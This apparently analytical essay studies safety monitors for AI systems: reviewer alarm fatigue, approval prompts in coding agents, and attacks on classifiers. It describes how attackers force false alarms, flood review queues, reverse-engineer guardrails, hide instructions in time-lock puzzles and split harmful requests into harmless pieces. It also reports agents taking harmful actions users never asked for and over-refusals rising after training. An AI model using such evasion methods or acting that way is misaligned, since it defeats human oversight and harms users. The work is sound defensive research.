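The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that researchers tried, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was mixing in short bursts of cases in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. It also caused more false alarms, though a developer worried about catastrophic misses might accept that. Known positive cases can also be planted throughout the work to keep people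 alert, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this was no better than having two people read each mammogram.

### How ignored alarms become misses

If a person makes the final decision, that person is in effect the last stage of a cascade. Let m be the share of dangerous cases that the monitor misses and r the share of correctly flagged cases that the reviewer wrongly clears. Then

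miss rate of the whole system = m + (1 − m) × r

Lowering the monitor's threshold reduces the share of real cases it misses, but may increase the share of flagged real cases that reviewers miss, because the extra false alarms make real cases rarer among the flags. For a reviewer who sees only flagged cases, the prevalence of real cases equals the monitor's precision.

Suppose a strict monitor misses 1% of dangerous cases but raises so many false alarms that reviewers miss 30% of the dangerous cases it flags, as the radiologists did in the clinic. Together, the monitor and reviewers miss 30.7% of dangerous cases. A looser monitor misses 5%, but about half of its flags are real and reviewers miss only 12% of those, so the total missed is 16.4%. A developer who chose the threshold by the monitor's miss rate alone would pick the strict monitor, even though nearly twice as many dangerous cases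 would be missed overall. This can happen without anyone deliberately flooding the reviewers with false alarms.

The direction of the effect probably carries over from medicine to AI monitoring, but these numbers may not. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analyzed had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and larger drops in prevalence went with larger changes in people's criterion. If only one flag in 500 is real, reviewers face rarer targets than in most of these experiments. But searching an image is different from reading a conversation, where a dangerous request may be obvious to any reader.

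Doctors also have information about their patients that the software lacks, which is why so many of their overrides are right. A reviewer at an AI company may have only the transcript and no way to check who the user is, so the reviewer could clear fewer cases correctly than a doctor does, even with the same care. But reading flags may be the reviewer's whole job, whereas a drug alert interrupts a doctor doing something else. In that respect, a programmer answering an AI agent's permission requests is more like the doctor.

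### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide the most direct evidence about how people respond to AI alarms. In its original default mode, Claude Code asked the user before running a command or changing a file. These prompts act as a very cautious monitor. They pause nearly every action that could do damage, so nearly all the alarms are false, and the protection depends on the person who answers.

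According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. As with drug alerts, that figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything automatically. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and involve choices that users care about. They may also be more likely to need changes than routine commands.

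Many users who get too many false alarms avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of internal users of its coding agent, Codex, allowed every command beginning with the word "python".

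To find out how well people review the prompts they do see, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

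The decline is consistent with alarm fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of approving commands from earlier work. Because they were working in a test environment, they also had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. The 13.6% figure is therefore probably too low for an experienced developer protecting valuable code, though Anthropic didn't measure by how much.

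Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers rejected only six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so a reviewer who approves nearly everything adds little to a fairly good classifier.

### Choosing to accept more misses

When Anthropic first built auto mode, it chose to add a second stage to the classifier's cautious first stage. This cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

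If false alarms occurred at random, auto mode would reach its limit of 20 blocks in a session after about 235 harmless actions on average with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. Using the first stage alone would soon have brought back the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace, and users would have gone back to approving everything or switching the checks off.

Anthropic called auto mode's 17% miss rate "the honest number" and said that whether it was acceptable depended on the alternative. Catching 83% of dangerous actions is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise run Claude Code with no checks, but it could be worse than the current practice of someone who reads every command carefully. Anthropic therefore advised against using auto mode as a substitute for careful human review of important systems.

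A rough calculation shows why the choice makes sense for the average user. If a quarter of dangerous commands come up in sessions with the prompts switched off, and users catch 13.6% of the rest, manual approval stops only about 10% of dangerous commands. The comparison with auto mode's 83% is loose because the figures come from different tests, but careful users would have to be common to close a gap this large.

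Anthropic has accepted more misses for some kinds of action, but it designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A leak can't be undone, and false alarms of this type are rarer and easier to put up with than those on everyday commands.

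Anthropic also reduced misses by giving the classifier more information rather than simply moving the threshold. For example, it told the classifier whether the agent was about to publish code in a public or private place. After these changes, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% on attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past the classifier. Those attacks were deliberately difficult, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

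Evidence from real sessions also favors auto mode, though less decisively. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions in either mode.

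Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. OpenAI had made a similar trade-off in April with Auto-review, in which a second AI agent judges any action that would take Codex outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of those and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, which left three questions for the user to answer.

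In tests with artificial examples, Auto-review caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Frequent prompts were pushing users toward having no reviewer, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, accepted that its reviewer would miss some dangerous actions.

### Reviewing actions afterwards

Another way to reduce interruptions is to let an agent keep working while a monitor checks what it has done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes such a system for companies that build on its models. The monitor reads an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent has misinterpreted its instructions, for example when handling sensitive data or deleting files. Depending on the configuration, the monitor can stop the conversation or only send an alert.

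OpenAI treats a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the user broke a rule or the agent disobeyed. It warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. After a stop, OpenAI tells the company to keep its records and have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended task. This is more useful than asking the reviewer whether to approve one unfamiliar command, because the reviewer can see what the agent did before and after it.

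Harmless work doesn't have to wait for the monitor, so checking everything doesn't delay users unless the monitor raises an alarm. But a false alarm that stops a conversation may do more damage than one in auto mode, because OpenAI's system has no general way to resume the conversation. A false alarm in auto mode usually causes a single retry.

The greater weakness is that the monitor may flag an action only after it is finished. A late alarm can still prevent the next step of a long attack or help someone restore a deleted file, but it can't make a leaked password secret again. In the cost rule, a late alarm therefore averts less harm than an early one. This is why OpenAI still recommends human approval for actions with serious consequences. Users are more likely to consider these requests properly if they see only a few.

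OpenAI has also used this kind of monitoring on its own staff's coding agents. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that over five months the monitor checked tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, few enough for a security team to read properly. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees could report only what they noticed, so it doesn't show how many incidents both they and the monitor missed.

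## How adversaries use the threshold and the review queue

The false alarms in hospitals and coding agents are mostly accidents, but an adversary can also cause them deliberately, to stop other people from using a service or to overload its reviewers. An adversary can also study which requests a monitor passes to learn how to get a dangerous one through. A Bloom filter is the simplest case, because an adversary can exploit only its false positives. It has no false negatives.

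### Bloom filters under attack

The usual formula for a Bloom filter's false-alarm rate assumes that lookups don't depend on the filter's earlier answers. Naor and Yogev (2014) dropped that assumption in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*. No sequence of lookups can cause a miss, because a listed item's bits stay 1. But an adversary who sees the answers can search for unlisted items that cause false alarms.

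One of their examples is a web proxy that keeps copies of popular pages on a slow disk and a Bloom filter of the pages' addresses in fast memory. Each false match sends the proxy to the disk for a page that isn't there. An adversary who could find false matches at will could make nearly every request trigger a useless disk search, denying service to everyone else. In another example, the filter holds a list of trusted email senders, so a false match lets spam through.

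Naor and Yogev define resistance to such attacks with a game. The adversary picks a list of n items, and the owner builds a filter from it, making random choices the adversary can't see. The adversary then looks up t items, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. Finally, the adversary names an item that it hasn't looked up and that isn't on the list, and wins if the filter flags it. The filter is resilient if no adversary with realistic computing power can win with probability above ε, the owner's intended false-alarm rate.

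They proved that a filter smaller than the full list can withstand any feasible number of lookups if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that such functions exist. To see why the filter needs them, think of its answers as the output of a function whose inputs are the list, the owner's random choices and the items looked up. An adversary who could reverse this function could work back from the answers to a list and a set of random choices that would have produced them. After enough random lookups, a filter built from these would agree with the real one on nearly all other items. The adversary could then search the copy for false matches without touching the original. The number of lookups this takes is at most proportional to

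m / ε₀, where ε₀ = 2^(−m/n)

Here m is the filter's size in bits, and ε₀ is roughly the lowest false-alarm rate that any filter of that size can have. A filter that answers partly at random still needs one-way functions. Without them, an adversary could defeat even a filter that changed after every lookup, although the bound rises to m/ε₀².

The repair adds little overhead. The owner uses a secret key to scramble every item before adding it to the filter or looking it up. The scrambling is a pseudorandom permutation, which never gives two items the same result and whose results look random to anyone without the key. A listed item still matches because it scrambles the same way every time. The adversary no longer gains by choosing items cleverly, since any item they pick reaches the filter as an apparently random one.

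Only the key takes extra memory, and the owner could publish the rest of the filter. In Naor and Yogev's timings, the secure filter was 41% to 53% slower than the fastest ordinary one, although they describe the gap as 20% to 40%. The difference was about 15 billionths of a second per operation. The repair suits a filter on a company's own server. A browser that carries its own filter, as early versions of Chromium did, would also have to carry the key, where an adversary could read it.

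A secret key doesn't eliminate false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, an adversary who tries items at random will still find a match about once in every 120 lookups, and may be able to reuse it. In the proxy example, each match works only once because the proxy then stores the page. In the spam example, each test requires a new email account, and the mail provider can block an address after the spammer abuses it.

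Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024) note in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* that attackers can slow lookups in Meta's RocksDB database by up to eight times by forcing false matches. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) applies attack-resistant filters to the kind of storage engine used in databases like RocksDB.

### Why a classifier is easier to attack

Scrambling the inputs has almost no effect on how well a Bloom filter works, because the filter already treats similar items as unrelated. It would destroy the patterns a classifier uses to recognize similarities.

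Almashaqbeh and colleagues studied the learned Bloom filter, which combines a classifier with a backup filter. The classifier gives an adversary new ways to force false alarms, such as slightly altering an item that the classifier already flags by mistake. Securing the backup filter doesn't prevent this. Their repair adds secret keys to a design in which the classifier sorts items into groups, each with its own Bloom filter. They proved that the repaired design withstands even an adversary who chooses every lookup. Both the original and the repaired design still catch every listed item.

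A monitor that has to judge new wordings can't rely on a fixed list, so an adversary can try to cause either kind of error. A jailbreak lowers a dangerous request's score until the monitor passes it, and a forced false alarm raises a harmless request's score until the monitor flags it. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a safety margin, that dangerous requests score 80 on average and harmless ones score 30. With a threshold of 60, an attacker has to lower a typical dangerous request's score by 20 points or raise a typical harmless one's by 30. With a threshold of 50, the attacker has to lower the dangerous request's score by 30 points or raise the harmless one's by 20. Lowering the threshold to miss fewer dangerous requests therefore makes false alarms easier to force.

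### False alarms forced on other people

An attacker who sets off false alarms on their own account does little harm to anyone else. The larger risk is that they plant a trigger in material other people will include in their requests, such as a shared template, a web page or a picture. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) found in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* that inserting about 30 characters of seemingly harmless text into other users' requests could make the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them.

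Later work extended the finding to pictures. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to photographs of everyday scenes and tested them on four classifiers that check images and text together. At the larger of two levels of alteration, 76% to 86% of the altered pictures triggered false alarms, depending on the classifier and the photographs, even though the attacker didn't know what users would ask about them. The attacker could also choose which violation the classifier reported, such as violence, so a user could be accused of a specific violation as well as refused.

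Simple image processing helped only partly. At the smaller level of alteration, 78.4% of the pictures triggered Llama Guard 3 Vision. Compressing the pictures first lowered the rate to 71.2%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61.4%.

The attack required full access to the classifier's parameters. Anyone can download these for some models, but not for a company's private one. The attack also rarely carried over to other classifiers. Pictures altered to trigger one of the four triggered each of the others less than 4% of the time.

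This suggests defending the system by having a different classifier confirm each flag before anything is blocked. Doing so increases misses. If each classifier independently misses 5% of dangerous cases, requiring both to flag a case raises the miss rate to 9.75%. Sending disagreements to a person or a stronger model avoids some of those misses but adds cases to the review queue. An attacker with access to both classifiers might also find changes that trigger both.

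Shi and colleagues had removed pictures that a classifier already flagged and replaced any questions that set off an alarm, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out. The four classifiers therefore flagged almost none of the unaltered pictures in a screened set, which doesn't show that they rarely make mistakes. The same paper found a safety classifier that blocked 76% to 81% of harmless text chosen to be difficult, and an attacker would hardly need to alter such text to cause a false alarm.

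Other researchers have worked on the model's own refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces some of them to harmless phrases that appeared in the dangerous examples used for safety training. Inside the model, the harmless questions it refused were more similar to those phrases than the harmless questions it answered were. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that when a model looks up documents before answering, harmful text in those documents could make it refuse a harmless question. They reduced such refusals by adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, while preserving its legitimate refusals. An adjustment like this helps with a model's learned caution but doesn't affect a separate classifier that blocks the request before it reaches the model.

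### Information leaked by visible blocks

An attacker can infer from each visible block that the request scored at or above the threshold, and from each ordinary answer that it probably scored below. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) shows that attackers can sometimes build a working imitation of a commercial system's safeguards from its responses alone. Attackers also automate their testing. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger method for jailbreaking models whose parameters attackers can't see.

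A developer could leak less information by hiding its interventions, as Anthropic at first did with its safeguard against helping rival AI developers. Anthropic expected that safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune. At that rate, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would deliberately weaken about 3,000 answers daily without warning, many of them probably to people doing legitimate work. A determined attacker could still notice that the answers were worse by comparing them with another model's.

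A block notice can name the broad subject and offer a way to appeal without showing the score or the words that raised it. Withholding the score limits what each response reveals, because a plain pass-or-block answer carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 100 could carry more than six. Harmless users still have to guess how to rephrase, but developers could give fuller explanations to verified users.

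Limiting repeated attempts gives more protection than secrecy. In tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, red-teamers made 198,000 queries to find one serious weakness in the final system. An attacker who needs even a hundredth of that number will probably set off many alarms that the developer can also see.

### Flooding the review queue

Reviewers have a fixed amount of time, so an attacker can hide a dangerous request among many planted alarms. Suppose a company's reviewers can read 1,200 flags a day and ordinary use produces 1,000. They finish each day with time to spare. If someone adds 400 planted flags a day, the total is 1,400 and 200 go unread. If the reviewers choose flags at random, a genuine one has a 1,200/1,400 chance of review that day, or 86%. In general, with capacity R, ordinary flags F and planted flags P,

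share reviewed the same day = R / (F + P), when F + P is greater than R

The first 200 planted flags a day don't reduce the share of flags reviewed the same day, because they only use up spare capacity. An attacker would have to plant 1,400 a day to cut that share to half. If 1 in 500 of the ordinary flags is genuine, there are two genuine flags a day, and 400 planted flags a day would leave about two genuine ones a week without same-day review. Reviewers may also read flags less carefully, because a smaller fraction of them are genuine.

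A wide safety margin makes flooding easier. A developer who deliberately flags requests that are probably harmless gives a flooder plenty of harmless text that will trigger flags. Those flags look like ordinary false alarms, so the developer has little reason to ban the account. False alarms on other users' requests also take up reviewers' time. If a more accurate classifier cut the ordinary flags from 1,000 to 800, the same reviewers could also read all 400 planted ones.

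The developer has to decide what happens to the 200 unread cases. If the monitor alone misses 1% of dangerous cases and reviewers never make a mistake, passing the unread cases raises the miss rate of the whole system from 1% to about 15%. Blocking them avoids these misses but denies service to ordinary users, who account for about 143 of the 200. Passing unread cases therefore benefits an attacker who wants a dangerous answer, while blocking them benefits one who wants to disrupt the service.

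By the cost rule, whether to block an unread request should depend on the kind of request. A developer could keep unread requests about pathogens blocked and let unread requests about routine programming through. Sending unread requests to a fallback model is a compromise, provided the model can handle the extra traffic and can't do much harm itself.

### Defending the queue

A developer can limit how many flags from one account reach the reviewers. If the 400 planted flags come from ten accounts and the limit is five per account, only 50 get through and the reviewers can keep up. If they come from 80 accounts, the limit does nothing, so its value depends on how hard it is to get new accounts. The system must also block flagged requests above the limit until someone looks at the account. Otherwise an attacker could use up the limit with harmless requests that get flagged and then send a dangerous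 one.

The limit will also catch some harmless users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 requests a month can expect one flag every two months. But false alarms aren't spread evenly, and a virologist who sends as many requests and triggers the monitor 5% of the time can expect 50 flags a month. Verified accounts with higher limits would help. Account limits don't work well against planted pictures, because those flags come from the accounts of people who used the pictures innocently.

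Grouping duplicates deals better with that case. If thousands of users upload the same altered picture, a reviewer can clear it once and the system can remember the decision, just as a false match in the web proxy stops working after its first use. If the 400 planted flags contain only 20 different texts, grouping reduces them to 20 reviews. But exact matching fails if the attacker changes each copy, and loose matching is dangerous because a group of similar-looking harmless requests could include a harmful one. A reviewer who clears a loose group should at least read its highest-scoring member.

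Ranking puts the most serious flags first. Anthropic has drafted a scale for a related queue, the jailbreak reports that outside researchers send in. The scale scores each technique on how much ability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could use it and how easily they could find it. The scores combine into a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it, which makes the ranking one-sided.

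An attacker who can make a dangerous request look mild would benefit if reviewers read flags strictly in order of apparent severity. With 1,400 flags and 1,200 reviews, the 200 lowest-ranked flags would never be read. If reviewers instead read the top 900 and a random 300 of the remaining 500, each low-ranked flag would have a 60% chance of review, though any of those 500 could be among the 200 left unread. Attackers who flood the queue with planted requests could also make them look severe, but that would give the developer a better reason to suspend their accounts.

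Delayed review helps if the flood is short. Five days of flooding leave 1,000 unread flags, which reviewers can clear in the next five days with their spare capacity of 200 a day. If the flood lasts a month, the backlog reaches 6,000, and reviewers working in order of arrival are five days behind. Anthropic analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact as an additional layer of defense. This can expose an attack spread over many requests and lead to a ban, but only after the attacker has the answers.

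An attacker might try to blind the monitor instead of overloading its reviewers. Defenders can detect this by planting known test cases, or "canaries". In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a canary check caught every case in which a probe had been blinded, but there were only eight or nine such cases, depending on how they were counted. The check also raised no false alarms in 603 clean trials, but the rule for setting its threshold guaranteed this, so little can be learned from that result.

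### The safety margin as a buffer

Anthropic argues that a wide safety margin protects against jailbreaks as well as ordinary classifier errors. With a minor jailbreak, the requests that get past the classifier fall inside the margin and are therefore probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak gives access to one dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak gives access to a whole class of them.

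The bell-curve example shows how such a buffer can work. Dangerous requests score 80 on average with a standard deviation of 10, and a jailbreak lowers all their scores by the same amount:

| Points by which the jailbreak lowers scores | Miss rate, threshold of 60 | Miss rate, threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 10 | 16% | 2.3% |
| 20 | 50% | 16% |
| 30 | 84% | 50% |

Lowering the threshold by 10 points exactly offsets a jailbreak that lowers scores by 10. If a jailbreak lowers scores by 30, the monitor still misses half of the dangerous requests, even with this wider margin. To bring the miss rate back to 2.3%, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 30, which would flag half of all harmless requests. A wider margin can therefore offset small drops in score with a tolerable number of false alarms, but not large drops. It also helps little when a disguise makes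 a dangerous request score like an ordinary harmless one.

Anthropic's claim is also partly true by definition, because a jailbreak counts as minor only if it stays inside the margin or reaches slightly beyond it. The claim's importance therefore depends on how many jailbreaks are minor. In its June 30 announcement that Fable 5 would return, Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. The best evidence concerns the Amazon researchers' method, which in Anthropic's tests got nothing from Fable 5 that weaker models couldn't provide. According to Anthropic, government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after its update agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

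Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". SecurityWeek reports that the hacker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities.

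Both sides could be right about what happened, since they use different definitions. Anthropic's severity scale offers a way to settle such disputes because it compares what an attacker gained with what other tools already provide. On that scale, a jailbreak used to find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today. The comparison would be more convincing if outside experts did the scoring, since Anthropic has an interest in finding that a jailbreak was minor.

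An attacker can shrink the buffer by combining answers from inside the margin. Each answer may be nearly harmless, but several together might not be. The classifier that Anthropic added in June to block the Amazon method flagged more harmless coding requests, and a developer who responded to every minor jailbreak this way would keep adding false alarms. Narrowing the margin later requires a classifier that is both more accurate and harder to fool. Anthropic says that making its biology classifiers robust to jailbreaks took research and testing beyond what was needed to reduce their ordinary errors.

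### Proved limits on filtering

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some attacks would defeat certain filters that read a prompt before it reaches a language model, however well the developer trained them. Such a filter runs much faster than the model and can query it during training, but can't see inside it. The filter must also pass most innocent prompts, which rules out a monitor that flags everything.

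The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that is quick to lock but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. One version requires squaring a number repeatedly. Each step depends on the last, so extra computers don't speed it up. The puzzle's maker knows a secret shortcut.

Ball and colleagues construct a model that opens such puzzles and follows the instructions inside, while the filter doesn't have time to open them. The construction hides each puzzle in the ordinary variation among innocent prompts, so a prompt that contains one looks like any other. The filter must therefore flag harmful and innocent prompts at almost the same rate. If it flags 95% of the harmful prompts, it also flags about 95% of innocent prompts of the kind they imitate. As with Xu's indistinguishable transcripts, the filter does no better than guessing, but here the transcripts do differ, and a filter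 with enough computing time could detect the difference.

The theorem proves that such models exist, but it doesn't show that current models behave this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may be contrived, but say that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses turn into real attacks. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed merely theoretical. The theorem also requires the filter to be much weaker than the model. They consider this realistic because a developer who had a trustworthy filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. Two related theorems apply to any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker.

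A separate theorem concerns filters that read the model's answer. For any model, there is another with a similar running time whose answers are harmful but indistinguishable from the first one's, even to a filter that runs longer than the model. The theorem relies on a measure of harm that the filter can't compute. Filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognize, as it might be in a complete weapon recipe. The theorem matters more for something like a complex business plan, whose harm may become clear only after someone carries it out.

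Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't make a model safe with filters that have no access to its internals. Probes read the model's internal activity while it works, possibly after it has uncovered a hidden instruction, so the theorem about prompt filters doesn't rule them out, but it doesn't show that they would succeed either.

### Harmful requests split into harmless pieces

An attacker may not need to disguise anything if each request is harmless by itself. Suppose someone asks an assistant which days an office is empty. A cleaner might need to know, but the same question could complete a burglary plan if it followed questions about the building's locks and alarms. A monitor that checks only the latest message can't distinguish these cases, so it must either block both requests or allow both.

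La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues call this a mosaic attack in *Reflections and Fragments* (2026). They proved that a monitor can't solve the problem in general by reading any fixed number of recent messages. If it reads the last 20, the revealing question may have come 21 messages ago. A monitor can avoid both errors only if it carries the relevant information forward, for instance in a summary updated after each message.

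Such a tracker can prevent every harmful outcome and still help harmless users only if two strong conditions hold. First, its summary must always distinguish points where answering is safe from points where it could lead to harm. Second, harmless users must never need an answer at a dangerous point. The second condition fails when a penetration tester and a criminal send identical messages, and the tracker cannot tell them apart however much memory it has.

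Perfect tracking can require a separate state for every combination of pieces the user might already have obtained. If m pieces matter, that means up to 2^m states, which is more than a billion for 30 pieces. But storing the current combination takes only one bit per piece, so memory is not the main obstacle.

Finding which combinations are harmful can be harder. Suppose the tracker has stored N items and can only ask an outside judge whether a given set of them is harmful when combined with the new message. If any single set could be the harmful one, the tracker may have to ask about all 2^N sets. Even if it chooses sets at random and tolerates some errors, the number of questions still grows exponentially. The tracker can avoid this by asking about all the items at once, provided that adding information never makes a harmful set harmless. That assumption seems reasonable for someone collecting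 instructions, since learning one piece doesn't make them lose another. A real classifier might still overlook a few important messages in a very long history.

La Malfa and colleagues also derive what happens when the tracker makes mistakes. If it treats a dangerous point as safe with probability at most δ, then over N turns

chance of a harmful outcome ≤ N × δ

With δ at 0.1% and 50 turns, the limit is 5%. The value of δ has to hold for the worst possible history, because a tracker could do very well on typical conversations and still fail on a rare one that an attacker deliberately creates. If usefulness adds up from turn to turn, a tracker that wrongly refuses at most 2% of the time keeps at least 98% of its usefulness.

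In one set of experiments, models learned to resist attacks by playing repeatedly against models trained to attack. This training cut the success rate of attacks on a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 from 15.4% to 7.3% on one collection of harmful requests, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless prompts from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a version of Google's Gemma 4, successful attacks fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from greater caution rather than a better understanding of how the pieces fit together.

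The theorems also cover attackers who work together, because La Malfa and colleagues treat a coordinated group as one attacker. A tracker then needs the messages of the whole group, so the developer has to keep users' data longer and identify which accounts belong together. If the group spreads its questions across services run by different companies, no single company has the full history.
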